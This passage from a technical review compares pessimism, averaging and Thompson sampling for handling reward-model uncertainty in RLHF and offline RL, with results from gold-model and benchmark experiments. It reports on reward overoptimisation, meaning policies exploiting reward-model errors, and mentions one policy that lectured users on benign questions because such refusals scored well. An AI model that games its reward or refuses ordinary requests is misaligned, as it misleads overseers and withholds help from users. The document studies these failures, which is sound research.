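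They do give a reason to prefer pessimism: the case that favours it is more common. Suppose the data contain a great many tries of 5 randomly chosen actions out of 10, and one try of each of the others. The bound for pessimism is then lower than the bound for optimism in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. RLHF data probably resemble the case that favours pessimism, because labellers usually compare responses from a policy that already gives reasonable answers.

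In *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) infer from these results that pessimism may have no special role in offline optimisation, but they find it effective for guarantees that depend on how well the data cover one particular policy. Their learner observes only the rewards of actions chosen by another policy, π_B. The usual estimate divides the observed reward by π_B(a), the probability that π_B chooses action a. They add a small positive constant γ to this denominator, which lowers the estimates slightly, especially for actions that π_B rarely chooses.

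With a suitable γ, the regret against a policy π* over n rounds with K actions is at most √(2C · n · log K), where C is the sum of π*(a)/π_B(a) over all actions. Gabbianelli and colleagues contrast this with the standard analysis of the unadjusted method, which has 1/π_B(a) for the rarest action in place of C. If π* always takes an action that π_B takes half the time, and π_B takes its rarest action once in 1,000 rounds, then C is 2, while the standard analysis uses 1,000.

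### A decision made once

A learner with a posterior over rewards can maximise expected reward instead of worst-case reward. If it picks response y with probability p(y), its expected reward is the sum of p(y) · μ(y), where μ(y) is the posterior mean reward of y. This weighted average cannot exceed the largest posterior mean, so for a single decision with no later data, no random choice beats maximising the posterior mean. The KL penalty does not change this, because the RLHF objective is linear in the reward.

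Suppose the rewards of ten responses have independent normal posteriors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an eleventh response is known to have a reward of 0.5. Greedy and pessimistic learners both choose the eleventh and get 0.5. A learner that samples once from the posterior chooses it only if all ten other draws fall below 0.5, which happens about 2.5 per cent of the time, so its average reward is only about 0.01. The drawn reward of its chosen response averages 1.54, so nearly all of the predicted reward is error.

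The result reverses if the learner can choose many times and sees the exact reward each time. Trying each of the ten uncertain responses once gives about 5 less total reward than taking the safe one ten times. The best of the ten then averages 1.54, about 1 more than the safe response in every later round, so the learner makes up the loss after about 15 rounds in total.

A single draw can still beat pessimism. Suppose one response's reward has a normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the alternative is known to be worth 0.5. A pessimistic learner that subtracts one standard deviation scores the uncertain response at 0, so it chooses the alternative and gets 0.5. A learner that acts on a single posterior draw chooses the uncertain response 69 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of 0.85. Sampling is less conservative than pessimism here, but a learner that uses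 the posterior mean does better than both, because it always chooses the uncertain response and has an expected reward of 1.

The posterior mean also corrects much of the error that the greedy learner in the bandit example made by using raw averages. Suppose the true rewards of actions vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The posterior mean then multiplies the result of a single try by about 0.08 and an average over 100 tries by 0.9. A lucky result of 2.5 shrinks to about 0.2, while the well-tried action's average of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.45, so the learner chooses correctly without a penalty. But if the prior's standard deviation is wrongly set to 3, the lucky result shrinks only to 2.25 and the learner again chooses the wrong action. Pessimism does not require a correct prior, although its penalty must be valid.

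### Proofs for sampling without a penalty

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, start from a pessimistic method. It considers every dynamics model that fits the data, where a dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and looks for the policy with the best value under the least favourable of these models. This has a worst-case guarantee but is hard to compute. They therefore propose an alternative called PS-PO, which uses no penalty:

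1. Compute the posterior over dynamics models from the fixed data.
2. Start with a policy that takes every action equally often.
3. Draw a fresh model and calculate each action's advantage under it, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average.
4. Multiply the action's probability by exp(η · advantage), where η is a small learning rate, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
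5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for T updates.

Their explanation is that the sampled models agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so the policy cannot consistently exploit any one model's errors.

Their analysis begins with a simpler method that draws one model and uses the best policy for it. Let L(π) be any lower confidence bound, computed from the data, on the value of policy π. The expected loss is at most the average gap between the optimal policy's true value and its lower bound L, plus a small term for the chance that the bound fails.

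The lower bound L has the same average for the true model's best policy as for the drawn model's best policy, by the same symmetry as in Osband and Van Roy's comparison for bandits. Unless the bound fails, the true value of the drawn model's best policy is at least L for that policy. As with pessimism, the guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy, even though the learner never computes L. Uehara and Sun call this implicit pessimism.

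The guarantee is loose, however. In the example with eleven responses, the best response is worth 1.54 on average and a single draw earns about 0.01, a loss of 1.53. Lower bounds that hold for all ten uncertain responses 95 per cent of the time are about −2.6 each, so the theorem permits a loss of about 4. The posterior-mean policy also satisfies the theorem, since on average it earns at least as much as the drawn policy, and its loss in the example is 1.04.

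For PS-PO, the expected loss is at most

(1 − γ)⁻² · [c · √(C · log(|M| · n)/n) + √(log|A|/T)].

Here n is the number of recorded steps, |M| the number of candidate models, |A| the number of actions, c a constant and γ the discount factor. C measures how poorly the data cover the optimal policy, averaged over the prior. The proof requires a correct prior and a model class that contains the true dynamics. Since the bound is also an average over the prior, PS-PO may do badly in environments that are unlikely under the prior. The bound applies to the best of the T policies, but the algorithm returns the last one, and the learner cannot identify the best one without new data.

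In a one-step problem with uncertain rewards, PS-PO produces a policy proportional to exp(η · the sum of all T drawn rewards). Fresh draws therefore act like the mean here too. With 1,000 draws in the eleven-response example, the average draw for each uncertain response is typically within about 0.03 of zero, so with enough updates the policy settles on the safe response. Because the protection comes from averaging, a developer with a reward-model ensemble can average the scores directly and skip the random draws.

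### A worst-case guarantee with a pessimistic prior

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that PS-PO has only a Bayesian guarantee and is practical only for small problems, where computing the best policy for a model is feasible. Their own method draws value functions instead of dynamics models, and alternates these draws with small policy updates. For any policy π that the learner might compete with, the loss is at most of order

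H · b · √(C(π) · log(|F| · |Π|)/K) + H · b/√T.

K is the number of recorded episodes, H the number of steps in each, b a limit on total reward and T the number of updates. |F| and |Π| are the sizes of the classes of value functions and policies, and C(π) measures how far the learner has to extrapolate from the data to judge π. The guarantee requires that F approximately contains the value function of every policy the algorithm can produce, and that updating a function in F by looking one step further ahead always gives a function close to F. It doesn't require a correct prior over environments.

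The researchers prove the same bound for two explicitly pessimistic methods. One searches all value functions consistent with the data for the lowest value, and the other adds a term that favours low values at the initial state. An earlier analysis of the second method gave a bound on the loss that shrank only as K^(−1/3), so halving the bound took eight times as much data instead of four.

But the sampling method is pessimistic too, because its prior favours value functions with low values. Feel-Good Thompson Sampling does the opposite, giving extra weight to models that predict high rewards. The bandit example shows why some bias towards low values is necessary for a worst-case guarantee that depends only on π's coverage. With a flat prior and no such bias, one of the 100 worthless actions almost always has the highest value in a draw, because each was tried only once and its value is still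 very uncertain.

### Sampling with and without pessimism on control benchmarks

Two methods from 2026, by partly overlapping teams, can be compared on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded movements by simulated robots. It has three robots and six kinds of recording for each. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert trained with live interaction.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PSPO, which it describes as free of pessimism. PSPO trains 100 dynamics models and uses ten at a time. Before each policy update, it gives more weight to models that are consistent with the current value estimates. It then draws models according to these weights, generates synthetic experience with them and trains the policy on it. PSPO applies no penalty for uncertainty, but it uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the one that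 produced the data, and it separately limits how far each update can move the policy.

In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) present PhyB, which they call a pessimistic variant of Thompson sampling. For each state and action, PhyB discards the five of its ten models that predict the highest value for the next step. It weights the rest in proportion to exp(−value/λ), the same kind of tilt as in the pessimistic reward formula of Hahami and colleagues. In practice it averages the five remaining predictions using these weights instead of drawing one. It also penalises departures from a slowly updated earlier policy.

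Averaged over the three robots, the scores are as follows. PMDB is an earlier pessimistic method that also maintains a distribution over dynamics models.

| Recording | PSPO | PhyB | PMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 30.6 | 30.7 | 30.8 |
| Medium policy | 97.2 | 93.1 | 92.2 |
| Training history of the medium policy | 95.1 | 90.3 | 85.9 |
| Full training history | 105.1 | 102.9 | 98.2 |
| Half medium, half expert | 112.9 | 112.8 | 110.7 |
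| Expert policy | 106.6 | 116.3 | 111.1 |
| All 18 datasets | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.2 |

PSPO and PhyB have almost the same overall average. PSPO leads by two to five points on medium-quality and training-history recordings, while PhyB leads by ten on expert recordings. Expert recordings cover a narrow range of behaviour, so pessimism should help most there, but about 70 per cent of that lead comes from a single robot. Both methods' scores are averages over only four training runs, and the methods differ in more than their pessimism. Lin and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029 for PSPO's lead over PMDB, which is about 0.06 in a two-sided test.

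During training, PSPO consistently overestimated the true returns, while PhyB underestimated them. PSPO's true returns still rose almost steadily, so its overestimates did not lead to overoptimisation.

### Where PSPO's robustness comes from

Lin and colleagues tested PSPO without the KL penalty towards the recorded policy, and separately with equal weights for all ten models. Without the penalty, scores fell by an average of 18.5 per cent, and by 41 per cent on expert recordings. Equal weights lowered scores by an average of 24.6 per cent. The median loss was 11 to 12 per cent in both tests. The averages are higher because some runs lost more than half of their score, on two datasets without the penalty and on five with equal weights.

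The KL penalty therefore accounts for a substantial part of PSPO's robustness, especially where the data are narrow. No test replaced the random draws with an average of the models' predictions, so the draws' contribution is unknown. The paper's appendix suggests it is small, because drawing a new model for every step gives the same objective as averaging the models. On one robot, the weights were also so concentrated that the ten models were equivalent to between 1.3 and 2 equally weighted ones, which left little variety to sample.

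PSPO's weights also differ from an ordinary posterior because they depend on how well each model agrees with the current value estimates, not on how well it predicts the recorded data. In an example in the appendix, two models are equally plausible, but one leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth −1. If the current estimate is slightly positive, the favourable model gets more weight, which raises the estimate further. With PSPO's default settings, the estimate ends up near 0.94 or −0.94 depending on where it started, although averaging the two models equally would give 0. The researchers prove that PSPO converges to a single answer only under a stability condition, and they have not established that their neural networks meet it.

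In a test of PhyB, Lin and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a single model from the pessimistic half, and the mean score over twelve datasets fell from 103 to 92. This result fits the argument for averaging when making a one-time decision, although the single model came from a set that was already pessimistic.

Other tests show that PhyB can be too conservative. On the half-expert recordings, the default version, which keeps five of its ten models, averaged 112.8. Keeping eight raised the average to 115.2, and keeping four lowered it to 106.3. The best result, 117.3, came from using five models and discarding none. Spreading the weights more evenly also improved all three expert scores, by 1 to 5 per cent. The researchers varied the number of models only on the half-expert recordings, which contain much good behaviour, so stronger pessimism might still help on poorer data.

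### Sampled dynamics and sampled rewards

PSPO and PhyB both sample dynamics, not rewards. In a language model the dynamics are known, because each new token is appended to the text, and the uncertainty is about the reward. This difference matters because redrawing the dynamics at each step can make an impossible route seem possible. Suppose a route crosses two bridges, and one model predicts that only the first is open while the other predicts that only the second is. The route is blocked under both models, but drawing a model at random for each bridge gives it a 25 per cent chance of success. Averaging whole reward functions cannot create this kind of error, because each response's average score is its posterior mean.

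The KL penalty result is more likely to carry over to RLHF, because PSPO's optimal policy has the same form as RLHF's, with value estimates in place of rewards. The offline theorem for greedy RLHF also relies on this penalty, rather than on random draws or pessimism.

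## Language-model experiments with a fixed reward model: penalties, averages and random perturbation

Language-model experiments with a gold model can compare random draws with a plain average, a comparison nobody made on the control benchmarks. Most of them test penalties for uncertainty, but the best-known one also tests held draws, although the researchers did not describe it that way.

### Five reward models in place of one

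Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 gold-model experiment with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the learned reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled comparisons covering 46,000 instructions. Human labellers often disagree on at least a quarter of such comparisons, so the researchers ran the experiment once with the gold model's labels unchanged and once with 25 per cent of them reversed.

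They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, starting from the same pretrained network. The models differed only in the order of the training data and in the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score. The researchers then optimised the average of the five scores, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty, usually 0.5 times the variance. They used best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates per prompt (a KL divergence of about 8.4) and PPO for 3,000 steps.

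With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter reward models, the average, the minimum and the variance penalty all beat the typical single reward model, by about 30 per cent in gold score with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the average did when the labels were noisy.

Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, with no notable loss of gold score. With noisy labels, the average did best at 0.1. The ensemble methods remained stable in noisy-label runs extended to 10,000 steps.

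Disagreement among the five reward models helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the average score, but only about 20 per cent when it optimised the average minus 0.1 times the variance. The policy trained on the average increasingly produced responses that some of the models overrated. Ensembles of three reward models did noticeably worse than ensembles of four, and adding a fifth model helped little.

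### A single reward model is a held draw

Picking one member of an ensemble at random approximates Thompson sampling. If training keeps that member until the policy converges, this is RLHF with a single reward model. The baseline of Coste and colleagues therefore also tests this approach. They optimised each of the five reward models separately and averaged the results. That average is the expected gold score of a system that picks one of the five trained policies at random for each response or, for best-of-n, one in which a randomly chosen reward model judges the responses to each prompt.

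Held draws did worse than the average in nearly every comparison. The table shows how often each combined method's answer had a higher gold score than a single model's answer to the same prompt, with 25 per cent label noise. If the two did equally well, the figure would be 50 per cent.

| Reward-model size and method | Average of five | Average minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-n | 57.7 | 61.3 |
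| 44 million, best-of-n | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-n | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-n, averaging provides most of the gain. In PPO, the penalty matters more, adding seven or eight points. With the smallest reward models in PPO, the average barely beats a single draw held fixed.

These results fit the earlier calculation, in which a held draw brings back the optimizer's curse that averaging removes. If the five models' errors were independent, averaging would cut the variance of the error to a fifth. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, if the reward models have no shared bias, the true reward of a policy trained on the average of n models approaches that of the best-aligned policy at a rate of 1/√n. Using four times as many models therefore halves the bound on the shortfall.

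Averaging can still fail badly when the errors are not independent. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers, including the model being trained, judged solutions to school maths problems. The reward was the average log-probability they assigned to the answer "Yes". The share of correct solutions rose at first, then fell while the averaged reward kept rising.

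The ensemble of Coste and colleagues only roughly approximates a posterior. Its members shared a pretrained network and all their data, so they probably disagreed less than draws from a true posterior would. Greater variation would probably make held draws worse on fixed data, because the gap between drawn and true reward grows with the variance.

A developer cannot easily pick out a safe member of the ensemble either. In one best-of-n experiment, the reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

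### The cost of caution when optimisation is light

If penalties make the policy too conservative, the effect should be easiest to see when optimisation is light. At that stage the policy exploits few of the reward model's errors, so a penalty has little overoptimisation to prevent but may still steer the policy away from good responses.

Coste and colleagues found no such drawback. With noisy labels, the minimum and the variance penalty matched or beat the typical single reward model at every KL coefficient, including the large ones that keep the policy close to the reference policy. With the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the methods differed mainly at high KL divergence, late in training. But these reward models were only 60 to 75 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons, and pessimism about a reward model's scores does less harm when the model is often wrong.

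Later work with other models shows some signs of a drawback. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method based on how small a change in the reward model would reverse a training signal. If an error in the reward model gives a response's advantage A the wrong sign, training reinforces a bad response or suppresses a good one. They use GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, with eight responses per prompt.

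The last layer of the reward model multiplies a vector of features h by a vector of weights. If the weights change by δ, the advantage changes by δ · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The smallest change in the weights that brings A to zero therefore has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

Training then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. For example, if A = 0.5 and the features lie at a distance of 2 from the average, Δ is 0.25, and ε = 0.1 shrinks the advantage to 0.3. If Δ is smaller than ε, the factor is negative and training pushes the response in the opposite direction. The researchers set ε so that Δ falls below it for a chosen share q of the responses in each batch, which means that q = 0.4 reverses the advantages of 40 per cent of them.

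They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions, using policies from two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The table shows how often the gold model rated the trained policy's answer above a reference answer. Some entries come from a single run.

| Win rate (%) | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
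|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Penalty for ensemble disagreement | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Constraint to familiar responses | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| Worst single reward function | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Advantage-sign method | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

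Training with a penalty for ensemble disagreement, which worked well for Coste and colleagues, did worse than ordinary training in all four summary settings and better in both instruction settings. Ono and colleagues used three reward models for the penalty, each smaller than the single model used for ordinary training. Their smaller size does not explain the worst result, because three full-size models reached only 5.9 per cent with Pythia 1B.

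The penalty had failed to prevent overoptimisation, which can happen when all members of an ensemble overrate the same responses. The result does not look like over-conservatism, because an overly cautious policy would have stayed near the 15.7 per cent it started with, and this one fell well below that. One of its summaries repeats the word "help" over and over.

The advantage-sign method did best in five of the six settings. With Pythia 1B, ordinary training peaked at a win rate of 55.8 per cent before falling to 21.0, while the advantage-sign method peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.0. Most of its final lead therefore comes from avoiding the late collapse. Win rates were lower with Gemma 3 as an independent judge, but the five trained policies ranked in the same order. The lead over ordinary training was much smaller with Qwen 3B. With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the win rates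 were 89.0 per cent for the advantage-sign method and 87.3 for ordinary training.

The feature distance also contributes less than the theory suggests. When Ono and colleagues left it out and used only the size of the advantage, the Pythia 1B policy still reached 54.3 per cent. So most of the improvement comes from weakening or reversing the signal for responses that score close to their group's average.

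The following results from the summary task, for different values of q, show when caution becomes harmful. Accuracy is the share of pairs of the policy's own responses that the reward model ranks in the same order as the gold model, averaged over training.

| Share of signals reversed (q) | Ordinary training | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, win rate | 21 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 53 |
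| Pythia 1B, reward-model accuracy | 53 | 61 | 60 | 62 | 63 | 65 |
| Qwen 1.5B, win rate | 67 | 66 | 65 | 64 | 60 | 54 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reward-model accuracy | 66 | 67 | 69 | 69 | 71 | 72 |

With Qwen 1.5B, more caution kept the policy among responses that the reward model ranked more accurately, but the policy became over-conservative and its win rate fell by 13 points. With Pythia 1B, whose reward model ranked responses barely better than chance during ordinary training, q = 0.4 nearly tripled the win rate.

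The right amount of caution therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is on the policy's own responses. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by win rate on the evaluation prompts, as judged by the gold model. A developer without a gold model would need new human labels to do the same.

### Penalties based on overlap and on disagreement between labellers

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train one reward model, PURM, to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. They fit both by maximum likelihood, averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over the two responses' reward distributions. If the means rank a pair against its label, a larger σ makes that label more probable under the model, so conflicting labels tend to raise σ.

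Their penalty uses u, the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other recent responses, rather than σ directly. The value of u ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). The policy trains on μ − λu, with λ = 10.

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO, and another language model compared its answers with those of GPT-4o. The policy won 14.6 per cent of comparisons before training. With a single ordinary reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1 per cent after 640 steps and then declined. Ensembles of five reward models delayed the decline to 896 steps, with peaks of 47.0 per cent for the average, 50.3 for the minimum and 47.8 for the variance penalty. PURM reached 54.7 per cent after 960 steps. The researchers give no measure of variation between runs, so the small differences among the ensembles are weak evidence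 that one method is better than another.

With λ = 0, training went about as well as with an ordinary reward model. With λ = 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy, an extreme case of over-conservatism. But a penalty does not necessarily make the answers themselves more cautious. When users asked how much alcohol they could drink per day or how to get free clothes, the policy trained with PURM answered, while the policy trained with an ordinary reward model lectured them, apparently because such refusals scored well.

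Oddly, the overlap measure depends on how unusual a response's mean score is. Suppose every σ is 1 and the means of other responses vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A response with a mean of 0 then has an average overlap of 0.71, compared with 0.26 for a response with a mean of −4. Their penalised rewards are −7.1 and −6.6, so the much worse response scores higher. A response with a mean of 4 gets a penalised reward of 1.4, which more than doubles its lead over the average response. PURM's gains may therefore come partly from amplifying high scores rather than from caution.

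Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, estimates uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble of networks that predict future reward and disagreement among three simulated labellers. The more they disagree, the less the reward counts in training. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer cases of reward hacking than with nine other methods, and competitive performance where the reward was correct. The tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots, where a designer can decide exactly which behaviour counts as hacking. The method also assumes that larger reward errors come with more disagreement, but the summary experiment with Pythia 1B gives reason to doubt this for language models.

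### Rewards drawn afresh during training

Ono and colleagues show that, in their setting, fresh draws also act like the average reward. They approximate the posterior over the last layer's weights with a normal distribution and show that averaging each advantage over it gives the ordinary advantage. Individual draws can still flip an advantage's sign, and about 16 per cent do so when the advantage is one posterior standard deviation from zero. Holding one of those draws fixed would repeat the reversal for the whole run.

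Sun and colleagues tested fresh draws directly. In one version of their training, they drew each response's reward at random from its normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They report that the overlap penalty worked better, but they give no win rate for the random version. The theory would predict the penalty's advantage, because training on μ alone (λ = 0) also did worse than the penalty. They do not discuss how random draws compared with μ alone, which would be the useful comparison.

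Their draws also differ from Thompson sampling in two ways. Each response gets its own draw, so two nearly identical answers can receive very different rewards, whereas a single reward function drawn from a posterior would give them similar rewards. And σ partly reflects conflicting labels, which more data would not remove, so it measures more than epistemic uncertainty.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) added noise with a mean of zero to the reward. They asked a large language model to rate the aesthetic value of a text by giving a range within 1 to 100, with a wider range where people would disagree more. They drew the training reward at random from this range and treated the midpoint as the true reward. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that multiplies the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its reward. For each of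 six pairings of a policy model with a rating model, they trained 80 policies with each method.

The average true rewards of the two methods differed by at most 0.04 points in every pairing. The variance-weighted runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.14 to 0.20 points, compared with 0.22 to 0.42 for ordinary PPO. They also ended below the reference policy less often, in 6 to 41 per cent of runs, compared with 18 to 48 per cent for ordinary PPO.

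This experiment does not isolate the effect of the noise, because both methods trained on random rewards and no policy trained on the midpoints. It also involved little effective optimisation, since many runs failed to beat the reference policy. The variance-weighted runs also usually had a stronger KL penalty, which alone would make the runs more alike. The ordinary penalty had a coefficient of 1, while a uniform draw from an interval wider than about 3.5 points has a variance above 1.

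In a further experiment, Banerjee and colleagues used ten reward models and a separate gold model. GPT-2 policies trained on the average score fell below the reference policy in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 5 per cent under variance weighting. The two methods' average gold scores, 0.31 and 0.34, did not differ significantly.

Other methods produce random scores but average them before training. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites one such reward model, PIRA, which averages scores over several evaluation instructions and over random outputs of its final layer.

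### Randomising how strongly best-of-n selects

Randomness can also be added to the selection step without changing the scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose Best-of-Poisson in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. This variant of best-of-n draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean m, adds one, generates that many responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

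The random number of candidates makes the result resemble the exact solution to the RLHF objective. If the scores of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score x of the chosen response has density

(m · x + 1) · exp(m · (x − 1)).

The exact solution has a density proportional to exp(x/β). Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference policy exceeds that of the exact solution by at most 0.007 when both have the same average score. A developer can therefore use it to imitate policies with many different KL coefficients without training any of them. With m = 10, the method generates 11 candidates on average and the chosen score averages 0.91, compared with about 0.92 for ordinary best-of-11.

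Best-of-Poisson still follows the reward model's ranking completely, so it approximates greedy optimisation rather than Thompson sampling. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for this method and for ordinary best-of-n, as selection gets stronger the true reward only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, a developer can search for the peak, but this requires true rewards for a sample of responses.

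### How to compare fixed and refreshed draws

Together, these experiments compare held draws with averages and penalties. They do not show how fresh draws compare with the average reward, or how the result changes when each draw is kept for longer. A gold-model experiment could measure both.

The experiment would need at least ten reward models, preferably trained on different random samples of the comparisons so that they disagree more where data are scarce. All policies would start from the same reference policy and use the same prompts. The training rewards to compare would be:

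- the average, the minimum, and the average minus a variance penalty;
- one randomly chosen reward model, replaced after every update, every 10, 100 or 1,000 updates, or never;
- the average plus independent noise for each response, with the same variance as the ensemble's scores;
- the gold score itself, as an upper limit.

If the earlier calculation is right, replacing the reward model after every update should give nearly the same gold score as optimising the average. Never replacing it is the single-model baseline of Coste and colleagues, and replacing it less often should give scores between the two. The version with independent noise would show whether it matters that a drawn reward model makes consistent errors across similar responses.

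Researchers should compare gold scores at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, not after an equal number of updates. Noise can slow the policy's movement away from the reference policy, particularly if training divides advantages by their standard deviation. After the same number of updates, a noisy method could therefore seem to prevent overoptimisation when it has only optimised less.

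If a method overoptimises, the gold score would fall from its peak while the training reward keeps rising. If it is too conservative, the gold score at low KL divergence would be lower than that of the policy trained on the gold score. A more direct test would include two styles of answer that are equally rare in the comparisons, one that the gold model scores as good and one that it scores as bad. Too strong a penalty would suppress both styles, while a method that ignores uncertainty might produce too much of the bad one.

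The experiment would also need repeated runs. In Ono and colleagues' Pythia 1B experiment, the win rate after ordinary training had a standard deviation of 5.4 points between runs. With that much variation, each method would need about ten runs for a five-point difference to equal two standard errors. For held draws, the runs should also cover all the reward models, because the average can hide a few policies that severely exploit their reward model.

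## Language-model experiments that keep collecting labels

When labelling continues during training, a learner can use randomly drawn rewards just to choose which responses labellers compare. A bad draw then wastes one label, and the policy never has to optimise the drawn reward. This use of Thompson sampling is the closest to the bandit setting.

### Double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, reported the first large savings in labels from this approach. They used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and handled each prompt as follows:

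1. Gemini Nano generates 100 candidate responses.
2. The learner draws a reward function and picks the candidate that it scores highest.
3. The learner draws another reward function and picks its favourite. If this is the same candidate, the learner draws again, up to 30 times, and then picks at random.
4. A simulated labeller compares the two responses.

The learner used double Thompson sampling, so called because each response in the pair has its own draw. It updated its reward model after every 32 comparisons.

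The draws came from an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input besides the prompt and response. Each value of this input, called the epistemic index, gives a different plausible reward function. Here the index selected one of ten small networks that all took the same fixed features from Gemini Nano as input. Each network started from its own random weights, and training penalised it for moving far from them, so the networks' predictions continued to differ where data were scarce. Using more than about ten networks brought little further improvement.

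The epistemic network predicted single comparisons no better than an ordinary reward model, but it was much better at predicting several related comparisons together. Suppose half of the networks give response A a 90 per cent chance of beating B and the other half give it 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, as for a coin flip, but the chance that A wins ten comparisons in a row is about 17 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for a coin. Only a model that represents epistemic uncertainty can distinguish these two cases.

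Dwaracherla and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with three other schemes. Passive exploration, the standard practice, takes two random responses from the language model. Boltzmann exploration uses an ordinary reward model and favours high-scoring responses. It worked best when nearly greedy. Infomax picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the networks.

Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept refining its estimates for responses it had already identified as poor. In one example, the simulated labeller preferred the better of two responses 57.5 per cent of the time. Double Thompson sampling ranked the two wrongly at times, but its estimates remained uncertain and it recovered. Boltzmann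 exploration still ranked them wrongly after 40,000 comparisons.

The researchers tested each reward model by using it to choose the best of 100 responses, without training the language model. This limits the KL divergence from Gemini Nano to about 3.6, compared with 8.4 in the best-of-n experiments of Coste and colleagues. The savings therefore show that the reward model learned faster, but not that a policy could safely optimise it much further.

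### Training the policy on the new labels

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the policy instead of keeping the language model fixed. They also tested the earlier approach, which used a fixed model with best-of-n selection. It stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because the candidate responses never got better.

SEA generates candidates from the current policy and uses one draw from the ensemble to pick the first response. How it picks the second depends on who is comparing them. Users of a live product should see two good answers, so SEA uses another draw, as in double Thompson sampling. For paid labellers, it picks the candidate whose chance of beating the first response varies most across the ensemble.

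Liu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, mostly using the version for paid labellers. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as passive exploration. It also beat XPO, the exploratory bonus of Xie and colleagues, at all three sizes. XPO improved slightly on passive exploration with the smallest model but not with the larger ones. When GPT-4o-mini acted as a less predictable labeller, XPO beat passive exploration, but SEA still did best.

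SEA differs from XPO in more than its random draws, since it also chooses among many candidates and trains a separate reward model. Comparing three selection rules within SEA is therefore more informative. Choosing both responses by random draws gave the best responses during training, and choosing by uncertainty alone gave the worst. The best trained policy came from choosing one response by a random draw and pairing it with the most uncertain opponent. Uncertainty alone came second, and two draws came last. Liu and colleagues explain that two draws tend to select two similarly good responses, which provide a weak training signal for DPO.

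Thompson sampling's bandit guarantees concern the reward lost while learning. If the labellers are paid and only the final policy matters, showing them a poor response does no extra harm, and comparing two excellent ones may provide very little information.

### Random draws and optimistic bounds for choosing pairs

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models, used an epistemic neural network to choose one pair, and had a language model judge it. They then used the resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model.

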